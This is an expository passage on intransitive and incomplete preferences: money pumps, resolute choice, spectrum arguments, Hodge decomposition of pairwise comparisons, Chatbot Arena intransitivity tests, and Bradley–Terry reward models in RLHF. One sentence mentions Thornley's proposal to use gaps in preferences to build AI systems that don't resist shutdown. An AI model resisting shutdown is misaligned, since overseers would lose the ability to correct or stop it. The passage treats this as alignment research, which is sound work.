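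Baumann, whose example was Fred choosing between pizza, spaghetti and saltimbocca, replies that a rational person would stop trading once she saw what was happening. This reply doesn't work against the version with the payment first, because there the person sees everything and pays anyway. Baumann also says that the argument begs the question by assuming that cyclic preferences are avoidable. Transitivity isn't among Gustafsson's premises, but Baumann has a point about invulnerability, because if Fred has good reasons for each of his three preferences, he can't get rid of the cycle without going against some of them. Baumann concludes that a money pump could show at most a kind of irrationality for which Fred isn't to blame.

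Baumann adds that a similar argument applies to intransitive indifference, like the coffee drinker's, which people are much more willing to accept. Gustafsson accepts the comparison but concludes that intransitive indifference is irrational too, though he needs additional premises to show it.

### Sticking to a plan

The professor could also decide at the start to refuse all three offers and then stick to that plan. Edward McClennen defended this kind of *resolute choice* in 1990. By the professor's own preferences, a resolute professor, who keeps A for free, does better than one who uses backward induction and pays $20 for it.

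The difficulty comes at offer 3, where he prefers C to A and no longer risks losing money. Gustafsson considers several answers to why he would refuse C at that point.

He might act against his preference, but Gustafsson considers this irrational because the preference is supposed to take into account everything he cares about. A defender can say that the plan saved him $20. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason to adopt the plan, but at offer 3 the alternative is C, no longer A⁻.

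He might change his preferences when he makes the plan, so that he comes to like A best. But then he escapes by giving up the cycle, which supports the view that he shouldn't have had it. Or he might bind himself so that he can't accept later offers. The original problem didn't include that option, and if it did, the dean could make it too expensive to use.

Finally, he might care about keeping to his plans, or about not being exploited. He would then prefer A with the plan kept to C with the plan broken. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about either for its own sake, because a past decision gives no reason to act once the reasons for it are gone. But people do value keeping their resolutions, and the argument here depends on a judgment about what they can reasonably value.

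Rabinowicz agrees that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but argues that rationality doesn't require resoluteness, because rationality applies to each action separately. That leaves open whether rationality permits resoluteness. If it does, a rational person with cyclic preferences can avoid exploitation by being resolute.

### The case for some cycles

Baumann thinks a cycle can be rational when a person uses two or more criteria and at least one of them is non-linear. Fred, for example, weighs both taste and price, and a price difference of $4 counts for more than twice as much with him as a difference of $2. Kurt cares only about taste, but he prefers a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach and a peach to a banana. Baumann finds Kurt's preferences hard to understand and thinks he is irrational. By "rational" Baumann means only "not irrational", and he doesn't claim that reason ever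 demands a cycle. He names the economist Paul Anand among those who agree that rationality doesn't require transitivity.

An obvious objection is that Fred should rate each meal on taste and price together, then compare the ratings. Baumann answers that there is no fact about how good a meal is by itself, only about how it compares with another. Fred therefore can't remove the cycle by evaluating the meals separately.

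Fred values saving $4 at 0.799 when he considers it all at once, but at only 0.002 when he pays it in two steps of $2, so the same money counts about 400 times as much in the first case. If he considers each comparison on its own, he doesn't contradict himself. But he can see that the two steps lead to saltimbocca, and it is hard to say why he should ignore that when he takes them.

Davidson argues for transitivity without appealing to exploitation, by comparing preference to length. If "longer than" weren't transitive, we wouldn't know what it meant to measure length with a number, so we interpret the phrase in a way that makes it transitive. He thinks we should treat "preferred to" the same way. This is a good reason to want transitivity if we want to measure preferences with numbers, but Baumann denies that we can always measure them that way.

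Another argument is that preferences should guide choice, and Fred's cyclic preferences don't determine what he should order when all three meals are on the menu, though some theories let him choose by lottery. The encyclopedia notes the reply that preferences can matter even when they can't guide a choice. For instance, people have preferences between the outcomes of a lottery, although they can't choose which one occurs.

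### Describing the options more finely

Some cycles disappear if we describe the options in more detail. John Broome gives an example, which Gustafsson discusses, of a man choosing how to spend a holiday. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying would be cowardly.

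The cycle treats staying at home as one option. If we distinguish staying at home when the alternative is Rome from staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering, his preferences are

$$\text{home (not Rome)} \succ \text{Rome} \succ \text{mountaineering} \succ \text{home (not mountaineering)},$$

which is an ordinary ranking.

But this works for any cycle. With three options, we can label each one by the alternative it is compared with, which gives us six options. Each of the six appears in only one comparison, so no set of choices could form a cycle. If we may always relabel options this way, transitivity doesn't rule anything out. It also can't help us chain comparisons, because no two comparisons have an option in common.

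Broome's solution is to distinguish two outcomes only when it is rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson adopts a version of this rule. A person may reasonably care about being a coward, so the rule allows the new description that removes the cycle from the holidaymaker's preferences. But suppose he would also prefer mountaineering to a holiday at home with no cowardice involved. Then he has a cycle that the new description doesn't remove.

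The rule makes transitivity meaningful, but the theory is no longer purely formal, because we have to decide which differences it is rational to care about. For example, a regret-averse gambler may find $2 worse when the other gamble would have paid $3. If it is rational to mind this, we should treat $2 with regret and $2 without it as different outcomes, and her cycle may disappear. If it isn't, they are the same outcome, and she should give up her cycle.

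*A confusion about preference orderings* considers a money pump in which an agent moves from A to B to C and back to A forever, paying each time. If the agent values the whole history rather than its position at each moment, it may have no cyclic preferences. A person who buys a return ticket for a scenic railway ends up back where she started, with less money, but she wanted the ride. The professor is different because he wants a contract and gets nothing from the exchanges themselves.

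### Long chains of small steps

The philosopher Warren Quinn described a cycle that causes trouble without an exploiter. Doctors have fitted a man with a device that has settings from 0 (off) to 1000. Each setting hurts only negligibly more than the one before. Every week he can stay where he is or go up one setting for $10,000, but he can never go back. Each step looks worthwhile. But at the highest settings he would be in such pain that he would gladly return all the money to be back at 0. Quinn called him the *self-torturer*. His preferences form a cycle of up to 1,001 options:

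$$1 \succ 0,\quad 2 \succ 1,\quad \ldots,\quad 1000 \succ 999,\quad 0 \succ 1000$$

If he considers only the next step, he ends up at 1000 and regrets it. Foresight helps him stop earlier. Suppose he would accept an increase of up to 100 settings for the money, but not a larger one, and the offers end once he declines one. At 900 he would continue to 1000. At 899 he would stop, because continuing would take him to 1000, an increase of 101 settings. By the same reasoning, he would stop at 798, at 697, and so on down to 91. At 0 he therefore expects to reach 91, an increase he would accept, so he continues and ends up with $910,000.

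Adding ten settings at the painful end of the dial moves all his stopping points up by ten, so he would now go from 0 to 101. That is too far, so he refuses to start and gets nothing, because of ten settings he would never have used. Quinn's advice was to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though one more step will still look attractive when he gets there. This is resolute choice again, and it has the same difficulty.

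We might instead question whether each step is really an improvement. Even if the man can't feel the difference between 500 and 501, he may still be able to tell them apart by comparing each with 0. Gustafsson makes the same point about cups of coffee with different amounts of sugar. If the man took these indirect differences into account, he might find that some steps aren't worth $10,000.

The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin use longer chains to argue that "better than" itself is not transitive. One chain starts with three days of severe torture. A slightly milder pain that lasts much longer seems worse. A pain slightly milder than that, and again much longer, seems worse still. After enough steps, the pain is about as mild as that of a hangnail but lasts an extremely long time, and this seems better than the torture. If all these judgments are right, "better than" forms a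 cycle. Philosophers call this a *spectrum argument*.

Spectrum arguments rely on judgments about what is better, whereas the self-torturer's preferences are about what someone wants. Baumann accepts some cyclic preferences but doesn't rely on spectrum arguments. He doubts that we can compare intensity and duration as precisely as these arguments require. He also criticises the idea, which he attributes to Temkin, that different criteria may matter for different pairs. He finds it unsurprising that transitivity fails if we change the rules between comparisons.

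To keep transitivity, we have to reject at least one judgment in the chain. Suppose each step makes the pain 5% milder and doubles its length. If the badness of a pain is its intensity times its duration, each step makes it 1.9 times as bad. The hangnail then ends up far worse than the torture, so we have to give up the final judgment that the torture is worse.

Alternatively, there may be a limit to how bad a mild pain can be, however long it lasts. Suppose that a pain of intensity i lasting t days has badness

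$$i \times \frac{t}{t+10},$$

and that the torture has an intensity of 100. Its badness is then 23.1. The next pains score 35.6, 49.2, 60.5, 67.4 and 70.1, but the one after that scores 69.9. After 29 steps the badness is down to 22.6, which is less than for the torture, although the pain lasts more than four million years. This formula agrees with the judgment about the hangnail, but it implies that 96 days of pain at an intensity of 77.4 is worse than 192 days at 73.5. Most people would disagree if they considered that pair alone. With a different formula, the turning point would come somewhere else, but any utility function that ranks the hangnail above the torture has one.

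A third possibility is that some neighbouring pains are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Toby Handfield and Wlodek Rabinowicz showed that this can preserve transitivity, but that in typical spectrum arguments the incomparability has to be extreme. One incomparable pair isn't enough to preserve it. Suppose the only incomparable pains are x and the next one in the chain, y. Then y is at least as good as the hangnail, the hangnail is better than the torture, and the torture is at least as good as x. By transitivity, y is better than x, which contradicts the assumption that they are incomparable.

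If two steps are incomparable, there is no contradiction. But the pain just after the first such step must then be incomparable with both the pain just before that step and the pain just after the second, even though those two pains differ in value by at least as much as the torture and the hangnail. If we allow more incomparable steps, each gap can be smaller, but we give up more of the judgments that seemed obvious.

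Denying transitivity also causes problems. Jacob Nebel constructed spectrums that combine good and bad experiences. He argues that if we accept every step, we have to say that something good is worse than something that isn't good. He thinks this is impossible and concludes that spectrum arguments must go wrong somewhere. It is easier to believe that one step out of many is wrong, even if we can't tell which, than to believe that something good is worse than something that isn't good.

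### Gaps instead of cycles

An agent without cyclic preferences can still lack a utility function if some of its preferences are missing. Someone who is indifferent between two pizzas will take whichever comes with an extra dollar, but someone with a missing preference, or *gap*, may still have no preference after we add the dollar.

In *Why Subagents?*, the researcher John Wentworth argues that agents with gaps in their preferences are safe from money pumps as long as they have no cycles. His example is an agent that likes pepperoni and mushroom pizza more than plain cheese, and likes a pizza with both toppings best. It has no preference between pepperoni and mushroom, so it keeps whichever it has. Because the agent trades only for pizzas it prefers, and its preferences have no cycles, it can never return to a pizza it gave up.

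Wentworth describes such an agent as a committee in which every member has a veto. Here one member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms. He points out that when there are finitely many options, such a committee can represent any acyclic preferences, and each member has an ordinary utility function.

Wentworth later changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?* describes two friends, John and David, who share a pizza and exchange it only if both agree.

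| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. As a result, they can get stuck with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni. They would do better to agree in advance to drop these vetoes.

If one kind of offer is more common than the other, they may need to drop a veto only some of the time. Suppose that over many evenings they get 20 offers of anchovy for mushroom and 40 of pepperoni for anchovy. If they accept all of them, John gains 60 points and David gains nothing. If David gives up his veto in only half of the cases, they eat anchovy as often as before and replace 20 mushroom pizzas with pepperoni, so each gains 20 points. Wentworth concludes that agents with such gaps have a reason to fill them, which would give them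 a utility function.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that the friends' problem comes from considering one trade at a time. Under his *Caprice Rule*, an agent considers all the sequences of trades open to it and avoids any whose result is worse than another available result for one committee member and no better for the rest. It chooses freely among the other sequences. John and David would then trade mushroom for anchovy if they knew they could trade anchovy for pepperoni afterwards.

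Wentworth objected that agents usually don't know which trades they will get. Thornley answered that an agent can treat an uncertain future offer as a lottery and apply the rule to that. But he conceded that such an agent may have no reason to keep the gaps in its preferences if it gets a chance to fill them. This matters for his proposal to use such gaps to design AI systems that don't resist being shut down.

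Gustafsson has a money pump for gaps as well. Suppose an agent holds A and has a gap between A and B that small payments don't close. It gets up to four offers in turn, and accepting any of them ends the game:

1. Keep A but pay $1.
2. Keep A but pay $2.
3. Exchange A for B.
4. Exchange A for B and pay $1.

If the agent refuses all four offers, it keeps A for free. But at offer 4, it could accept B minus $1. A cautious agent therefore takes B at offer 3, since refusing might leave it with B minus $1 and can't lead to anything it prefers to B. Offer 2 is then a choice between A minus $2 and B, and the agent might choose either. So it accepts offer 1, paying $1 to avoid the risk of paying $2.

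The agent can avoid the money pump by planning to refuse all four offers and keeping to the plan unless it prefers to do something else. Gustafsson acknowledges that this would work. He objects only that it wouldn't be irrational to abandon the plan, since at offer 4 the agent doesn't prefer A to B minus $1. But the agent doesn't prefer B minus $1 to A either, so it has no preference that would lead it to abandon the plan. The professor with cyclic preferences could avoid the pump this way only by turning down C at the last offer, even though he prefers it to the contract he has.

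## How much of a set of comparisons can a utility function explain?

We can fit a utility function to any set of comparisons, even a cyclic one, but the best-fitting scores may still predict badly. When we know the choice probabilities, we can calculate how badly from the log odds around closed loops.

### Adding log odds around a loop

Let $\ell_{xy}$ be the log odds of choosing x over y, so $\ell_{yx} = -\ell_{xy}$. The *cycle sum* of a loop is the sum of the log odds around it. Suppose comparisons link all the options, directly or indirectly, and no choice probability is 0 or 1. Then Bradley–Terry scores can exactly reproduce all the log odds if and only if every cycle sum is zero. Luce's product rule is the same condition for three options. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves the equivalence for any comparison graph.

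One direction is short. If each log odds is a difference of scores, then

$$\ell_{xy} + \ell_{yz} + \ell_{zx} = (s_x - s_y) + (s_y - s_z) + (s_z - s_x) = 0,$$

because every score appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The same happens on longer loops.

Conversely, suppose every cycle sum is zero. Give one option a score of 0, and score every other option x by adding up the log odds along a path of comparisons from x to that first option. The choice of path doesn't matter, because if two paths gave different totals, going out along one and back along the other would give a nonzero sum on at least one cycle. Now take any compared pair x and y. One path from x goes to y first and continues from there, so $s_x = \ell_{xy} + s_y$, and the log odds are the difference of the two scores. The scores are unique up to adding the same constant to all of them.

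Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) point out in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* that exchange rates follow the same rule. We can give each currency a single price exactly when the logarithms of the exchange rates sum to zero around every loop. Otherwise a trader could profit by exchanging money in a circle, as the dean did with the professor's contracts. They checked the rates between seven currencies and found that the sums were zero, apart from rounding.

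If the agent has compared m pairs among n connected options, we only have to check m − n + 1 suitably chosen loops, because these determine all the others. For ten options with every pair compared, that is 36 loops. If there is exactly one path between any two options, there are no loops, and scores fit perfectly whatever the agent's other preferences are. Singh and Davidov (2026) note in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that their tests can never detect a misfit in that case. So an agent who compares x with z only by way of y learns nothing about whether her preferences are consistent.

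### Scores and circulation

When some cycle sums aren't zero, Jiang and colleagues choose the scores that minimise

$$\sum w_{xy}\bigl(\ell_{xy} - (s_x - s_y)\bigr)^2,$$

where the sum runs over the compared pairs and $w_{xy}$ is the number of times the agent compared x with y. This is Armstrong's least-squares method with log odds in place of his weights. It splits the log odds into a transitive part, which consists of the differences $s_x - s_y$, and a cyclic part, which is whatever remains. The split is called the *Hodge decomposition*, after a theory from geometry.

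If the agent compares every pair equally often, we can find the scores by hand. At the best fit, the remainders in an option's comparisons add up to zero, since otherwise we could improve the fit by raising or lowering its score. For n options whose scores average zero, this gives

$$s_x = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{y \ne x} \ell_{xy}.$$

An option's score is the sum of its log odds against the others, divided by the number of options. If we record only which option wins each comparison, as +1 or −1, the formula ranks the options by number of wins. Voting theorists call this the Borda count.

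Suppose an agent's log odds are 1.2 for A over B, 0.9 for B over C and 0.3 for C over A. She chooses A over B 77% of the time, B over C 71% and C over A 57%, so her preferences form a cycle. The scores are

$$s_A = \frac{1.2 - 0.3}{3} = 0.3, \qquad s_B = \frac{0.9 - 1.2}{3} = -0.1, \qquad s_C = \frac{0.3 - 0.9}{3} = -0.2.$$

| Comparison | Log odds | Difference of scores | Circulation |
|---|---|---|---|
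| A over B | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| B over C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| C over A | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| Sum of squares | 2.34 | 0.42 | 1.92 |

The cycle sum of 2.4 is spread evenly over the three links, so each carries 0.8 of circulation. The squares in the last two columns add up to the total of the squares in the first, so we can express each part as a share of that total. The cyclic part accounts for 1.92/2.34, or 82%. The scores are poor predictors. For example, they imply that the agent would choose C over A only 38% of the time.

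Ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting maximises the likelihood of the observed choices instead of minimising squared errors, and gives slightly different scores of 0.26, −0.08 and −0.18. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, point out that with win-or-lose data, the two methods can disagree even when every pair is compared equally often. The function that turns scores into probabilities is nonlinear, so the two methods weigh errors differently.

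The cyclic share also depends on how often each pair is compared. If the agent compared A with B and B with C ten times as often as she compared C with A, most of the fit's error would fall on the rare comparison. The cyclic share would drop from 82% to 21%, even though her choice probabilities would be the same.

### Triangles and longer loops

Jiang and colleagues divide the cyclic part further, into circulation around triangles and circulation that appears only in longer loops. Suppose an agent has compared four options in a ring, A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, and the log odds of preferring the first option in each pair are 0.5. The log odds around the loop sum to 2, but no three of the options have all been compared with each other, so checking triangles would not reveal the cycle.

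Suppose she also compares A with C, and the log odds are v. The triangle A, B, C sums to 1 − v, and the triangle A, C, D sums to 1 + v. No value of v makes both sums zero, so at least one triangle must be inconsistent. When every pair has been compared, we can cut any loop into triangles this way, so the long-loop part is always zero and checking triangles is enough to find any inconsistency.

Even when most ratings are missing, nearly every pair of items can still have a comparison. In the ratings Netflix released for a competition, about 99% of possible viewer-film combinations had no rating, but fewer than 0.22% of the pairs of films had no viewer who had rated both. Jiang and colleagues think a long-loop part is very unlikely in such a dense graph.

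They suggest that the division can show where a ranking is reliable. If most of the inconsistency is in triangles, people may disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and about how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, but still agree that the second group is better than the first. This is only a rough guide, because when people have compared every pair, all the inconsistency is in triangles, including any that contain both hamburgers and caviar. Checking the triangles themselves is safer.

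The researchers did this for six films, using ratings that the same viewer gave in the same month. For each triangle, they divided the circulation on a link by the difference between the two films' scores. The ratio exceeded 1 only twice (3.6 and 4.1), both times on the link between *Witness* and *October Sky*. The order of these two films also depended on how the ratings were combined.

### A nonzero cycle sum without a preference cycle

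Every preference cycle has a nonzero cycle sum, because all its log odds are positive, but a nonzero cycle sum can also occur without a preference cycle. For example, the inmates' choices between rectangles satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, so they contain no preference cycle. Their log odds around the loop still sum to about 1.03, and the cyclic part accounts for 10% of the sum of squared log odds.

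The cyclic share can even be larger for transitive preferences than for cyclic ones:

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Cyclic share | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 73% | 52% | 60% | $A \succ B \succ C$, $A \succ C$ |
| 95% | 52% | 48% | 38% | $A \succ B \succ C \succ A$ |

In the first row, the direct preference for A over C is much weaker than the two links imply. The second row has a real cycle, but two of its links are so weak that giving A a much higher score than the others explains most of the data. With three equally compared options, a cyclic share below one third rules out a preference cycle, and a share above two thirds guarantees one. For shares between one third and two thirds, we have to check which option wins each comparison.

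The same thing happens in larger sets. Suppose someone has a fixed ranking of ten options and picks the better one 80% of the time in every comparison. This is the simplest model of a transitive person who makes mistakes. The log odds are the same for neighbouring options as for the first and last, so the log odds along a chain don't add up to the log odds between its ends. The cyclic part accounts for 27% of the sum of squared log odds, and this share approaches a third as the number of options grows.

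The names "transitive part" and "cyclic part" are therefore a little misleading. The transitive part contains only preferences whose strengths add, so transitive preferences whose strengths don't add fall partly in the cyclic part. To distinguish the two problems, Jiang and colleagues call a nonzero sum *inconsistency* and a preference cycle *intransitivity*.

Elo ratings, used in chess, are Bradley–Terry-type scores updated after each game. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) proves that Elo fails to recover the transitive component of some simple transitive games. The paper's alternative rating system, which doesn't assume that strengths add, predicted results in real games significantly better than Elo.

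### Reversing as few preferences as possible

If we care only about which option wins each comparison, we can look for the ranking that contradicts the fewest preferences, perhaps giving strong preferences more weight. Computer scientists call the set of preferences that this ranking contradicts a *minimum feedback arc set*. In the example with a cyclic share of 82%, the smallest change that removes the cycle is to reverse the weakest preference, C over A, which leaves the ranking A, B, C. The least-squares scores give the same order.

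The methods differ on a pure cycle, where all three log odds are equal. Least squares gives every option a score of zero, which treats the options equally but replaces all three of the agent's preferences with indifference. The other method keeps two of the preferences and reverses the third, but the choice of which to reverse is arbitrary because all three are equally strong.

A tiny change in the data can settle the arbitrary decision. If the log odds are 1, 1 and 0.99, reversing the weakest link produces a definite ranking that doesn't show how close the decision was. The least-squares scores are 0.003, 0 and −0.003, which show that the options are almost tied.

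For more options, the rankings can differ widely. Jiang and colleagues cite a theorem by Saari and Merlin that compares the fewest-reversals ranking with the Borda count when votes are complete. The top option in either ranking always comes above that ranking's bottom option in the other ranking, but nothing else has to agree. If one option beats every other in direct comparisons, the fewest-reversals ranking always puts it first, whereas the Borda count is only certain to put it above an option that loses to all the others.

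The minimum number of reversals is the better measure of intransitivity because it is zero exactly when there is no preference cycle. The person who picks the better option 80% of the time needs no reversals, even though her cyclic share is 27%. But finding the minimum is NP-hard, and even 20 options have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible rankings. Song, Yang and Zang (2026) note in *Tournament Ranking* that when every pair has been compared, polynomial-time algorithms can get as close to the minimum as we like, though greater precision takes longer. Least squares needs only about $n^3$ steps for $n$ options.

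### Votes between chatbots

With real data, we estimate the log odds from a limited number of choices, so the estimates around a cycle would almost never sum to exactly zero, even if scores described the agent perfectly. To claim that scores don't fit, we have to show that the cyclic part is larger than we would expect from chance alone.

Singh and Davidov developed tests for this, mainly for comparisons that have a margin as well as a winner. They add up the squared remainders, weighted by the number of comparisons, and calculate how large the total would be from random error alone. When every pair has been compared equally often, the tests can detect weaker circulation as the number of options grows. In results from the National Basketball Association, they found persistent cyclical structure among the teams.

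Xing ran a similar test on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two language models' answers. The dataset contains 57,477 comparisons between 64 models. Xing dropped the ties, which made up 31% of the data, and kept only pairs with at least 100 decisive votes. The largest connected group had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes, which leaves 43 independent loops to check.

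The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the squared total. To see how much of this could be noise, Xing fitted Bradley–Terry scores and used them to simulate 2,000 sets of votes of the same size. The simulated sets had an average cyclic share of 2.5%, and 5% of them exceeded 3.5%. A share of at least 4.2% would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.008). It is therefore implausible that any set of scores generated these votes, but the scores still account for nearly all of the squared total.

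Xing also derives a rule for what the misfit costs, the *one-eighth law*. The cost is the extra information we need to record each choice if we rely on the scores' predictions instead of the true probabilities. For log odds near zero,

$$\text{cost per comparison} \approx \tfrac{1}{8} \times \text{average squared circulation},$$

where the average gives more weight to pairs with more votes. The eighth comes from two approximations. Near even odds, changing the log odds by c changes the probability by c/4. Using a probability that is wrong by d costs about $2d^2$, and $2(c/4)^2 = c^2/8$. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

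In the example with a circulation of 0.8, the law gives a loss of 0.08 nats, or 0.115 bits, while the best Bradley–Terry fit loses 0.103 bits. For the Arena votes, the law gives 0.0038 bits per vote and the actual loss is 0.0034, even though some of the log odds were as large as 1.8. After a rough correction for noise, Xing estimates the real loss at about 0.0013 bits per vote, which is about what we would lose by predicting 50% for a model that wins 52% of the time.

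The result depends somewhat on how we treat the data. It holds if we require at least 50 votes per pair (p = 0.046) or at least 200 (p = 0.008). If we count ties as half a win for each side, it becomes borderline (p = 0.06), and it disappears when we also include pairs with few votes. The test covers only the pairs that the website selected for comparison.

Xing also did not identify a particular cycle. No single triangle stood out more than we would expect among so many, so the evidence shows only that the overall misfit is too large. Transitive preferences can also easily produce a cyclic share of 4.2%. Xing suggests that voters find some differences harder to notice than others, but acknowledges that pooling votes from different people and prompts could have the same effect.

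Similarity between models is another likely source of misfit. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry scores predict. The ratio was 1.26 for different sizes of model from one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. The pattern is the same as with the two bicycles, where a small advantage is easy to see because everything else is the same.

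Such an effect produces nonzero cycle sums without any preference cycle. Suppose the log odds are 0.5 for a company's new model over a competitor and 0.2 for the company's old model over that competitor. Scores that fit both would predict 0.3 for the new model over the old one. If the actual figure is 1.37 times as large, or 0.41, the loop sums to 0.11, but the new model still beats the old one and both beat the competitor. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for similarity, the order of the leaderboard barely changed. The correction matters more to a company that wants to know how often users will prefer its new model to its old one.

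## What utility function does a learner get from cyclic comparisons?

A leaderboard needs one score for each chatbot. Developers who train a chatbot on human feedback need a score for every answer it might give, including answers that nobody has compared. They get these scores from a reward model, which they fit to people's choices whether or not the choices are consistent.

### Training a reward model

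Annotators read a prompt and two answers, then pick the answer they prefer. The reward model, usually a neural network, takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. If the winning answer has score $s_w$ and the losing one has score $s_l$, the *logistic loss* for that comparison is

$$\ln\bigl(1+e^{-(s_w-s_l)}\bigr).$$

The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the observed choice. It is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the winner is 2 points ahead and 2.13 when the winner is 2 points behind. Training reduces the average loss in small steps. Each comparison pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the opposite result. That probability is 50%, 12% and 88% in these three cases.

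The developers then train the chatbot to give answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show that training ideally multiplies the probability of an answer with score s by $e^{\kappa s}$, apart from a factor that is the same for every answer. Here κ sets how strongly the chatbot follows the scores. If κ is 5, a lead of half a point multiplies an answer's odds against a rival by about 12, so small errors in the scores can matter a lot. *Direct preference optimization*, a popular alternative, trains the chatbot without a separate reward model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that it still relies on the Bradley–Terry model to turn pairwise choices into a score for each answer.

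### Counting wins

Let us first give every option its own score, as in a table, and leave neural networks for later. If we raise the score of option x slightly, the total loss changes in proportion to x's predicted wins minus its observed wins. At the minimum this difference is zero for every option:

$$\sum_{y} n_{xy}\,p_{xy} = \sum_{y} \frac{n_{xy}}{1+e^{-(s_x-s_y)}}$$

Here $n_{xy}$ is the number of comparisons between x and y. The left side is the number of times x won, and the right side is the number of wins the scores predict. Halpern and colleagues trace this condition to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, whose work came before Bradley and Terry's.

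When every pair is compared equally often, the option with more wins always gets the higher score. This is because, if we also compare each option with itself and count that as half a win, every option faces the same opponents, so its predicted wins depend only on its own score and rise with it.

The fit therefore learns nothing from the comparisons except each option's total number of wins. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) describes a change that leaves these totals alone. If k has beaten l, l has beaten m and m has beaten k, we can reverse all three results, and each option loses one win and gains another. We can use this to build two agents with very different preferences and the same utility function:

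| | First agent | Second agent | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 90% | 57% |
| B over C | 60% | 90% | 57% |
| A over C | 60% | 30% | 63% |

With 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 120 times, B 100 times and C 80 times for both agents, so both get fitted scores of 0.27, 0 and −0.27. These scores describe the first agent fairly well. The second agent has a strong cycle, and the choice probabilities predicted from the scores are each off by 33 percentage points. As with least squares, a perfectly symmetric cycle gives every option the same score, here because all the options have the same number of wins.

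Sometimes no finite scores minimise the loss. As *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* explains, Lester Ford showed in 1957 that finite minimising scores exist exactly when we cannot split the options into two groups such that one group won every comparison against the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates this condition as being able to get from any option to any other by following arrows from winners to losers.

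An agent who always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A meets this condition, and her scores are all zero. An agent who always follows the ranking A, B, C does not meet it, and her scores have no best fit because spreading them further apart always reduces the loss. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) describes a player who has won at least once and never lost, whose score goes to infinity. In practice, the sizes of such scores depend on when training stops, or on an added penalty for large scores.

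### The closest Bradley–Terry model

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe what the fit is aiming at when no scores are exactly right. They prove that, apart from a constant, the expected loss is proportional to an average over the compared pairs of

$$p_{xy}\ln\frac{p_{xy}}{q_{xy}} + (1-p_{xy})\ln\frac{1-p_{xy}}{1-q_{xy}},$$

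where $q_{xy}$ is the probability that the scores predict. This expression is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. It is the cost in extra information that Xing's one-eighth law approximates. The average gives each pair a weight equal to its share of the comparisons. So the learner gets the Bradley–Terry model that is closest to the agent's choice probabilities, with "closest" defined by whichever pairs somebody decided to compare.

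Pukdee and colleagues tested this on artificial data. They started with choice probabilities that fit the Bradley–Terry model, then changed them so that no scores fit exactly but the closest scores stayed the same. A small neural network trained on 131,072 comparisons came close to those scores in both cases. Its predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the original data and 6.6 points for the altered data. More comparisons had brought the learned scores closer to the best-fitting ones, but they can't remove the error that remains because no scores fit the altered probabilities exactly.

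They also give a condition under which scores fit exactly. It is enough that the winner and the loser of each recorded comparison are statistically independent, given the prompt. The score of an answer is then

$$s_y = \ln\frac{\text{share of winners that are } y}{\text{share of losers that are } y}.$$

For example, suppose winners and losers are drawn independently, with winners 50% A, 30% B and 20% C, and losers 20% A, 30% B and 50% C. A beats B in 15% of the draws and loses to B in 6%, so the odds are 2.5 to 1. The odds for B over C are the same, and the odds for A over C are 6.25 to 1, which is 2.5 squared. Independence isn't necessary for scores to fit exactly, because changing how often each pair appears can break it without affecting the choice probabilities. But if scores fit exactly, some set of comparisons with the same choice probabilities satisfies it.

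Developers can make the condition hold by having one system write good answers and another write bad ones, independently of each other. The condition is likely to fail if they make each good answer by editing a bad one. A good fit to data made the first way shows that the data have the right form, but not that people would agree with the labels.

### How the choice of pairs sets the ranking

The fitted utility function can reverse a majority preference even when there is no cycle. Suppose people choose A over B 52.5% of the time, A over C 52.5% of the time, and B over C 73.1% of the time. The majorities give the ranking A, B, C. But with 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 105 times and B wins 120.6 times on average, so B gets the highest score. With C's score set to zero, B scores 0.63 and A scores 0.42. The learner therefore predicts that people will choose B over A 55% of the time, when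 they actually do so 47.5% of the time.

If nobody compares B with C, the scores fit perfectly and A comes first, 0.1 ahead of both B and C. But for every 100 comparisons of A with B and 100 of A with C, 14 comparisons of B with C are enough to put B first. Whoever chooses which pairs to show people can therefore change which option wins, even though people's preferences stay the same.

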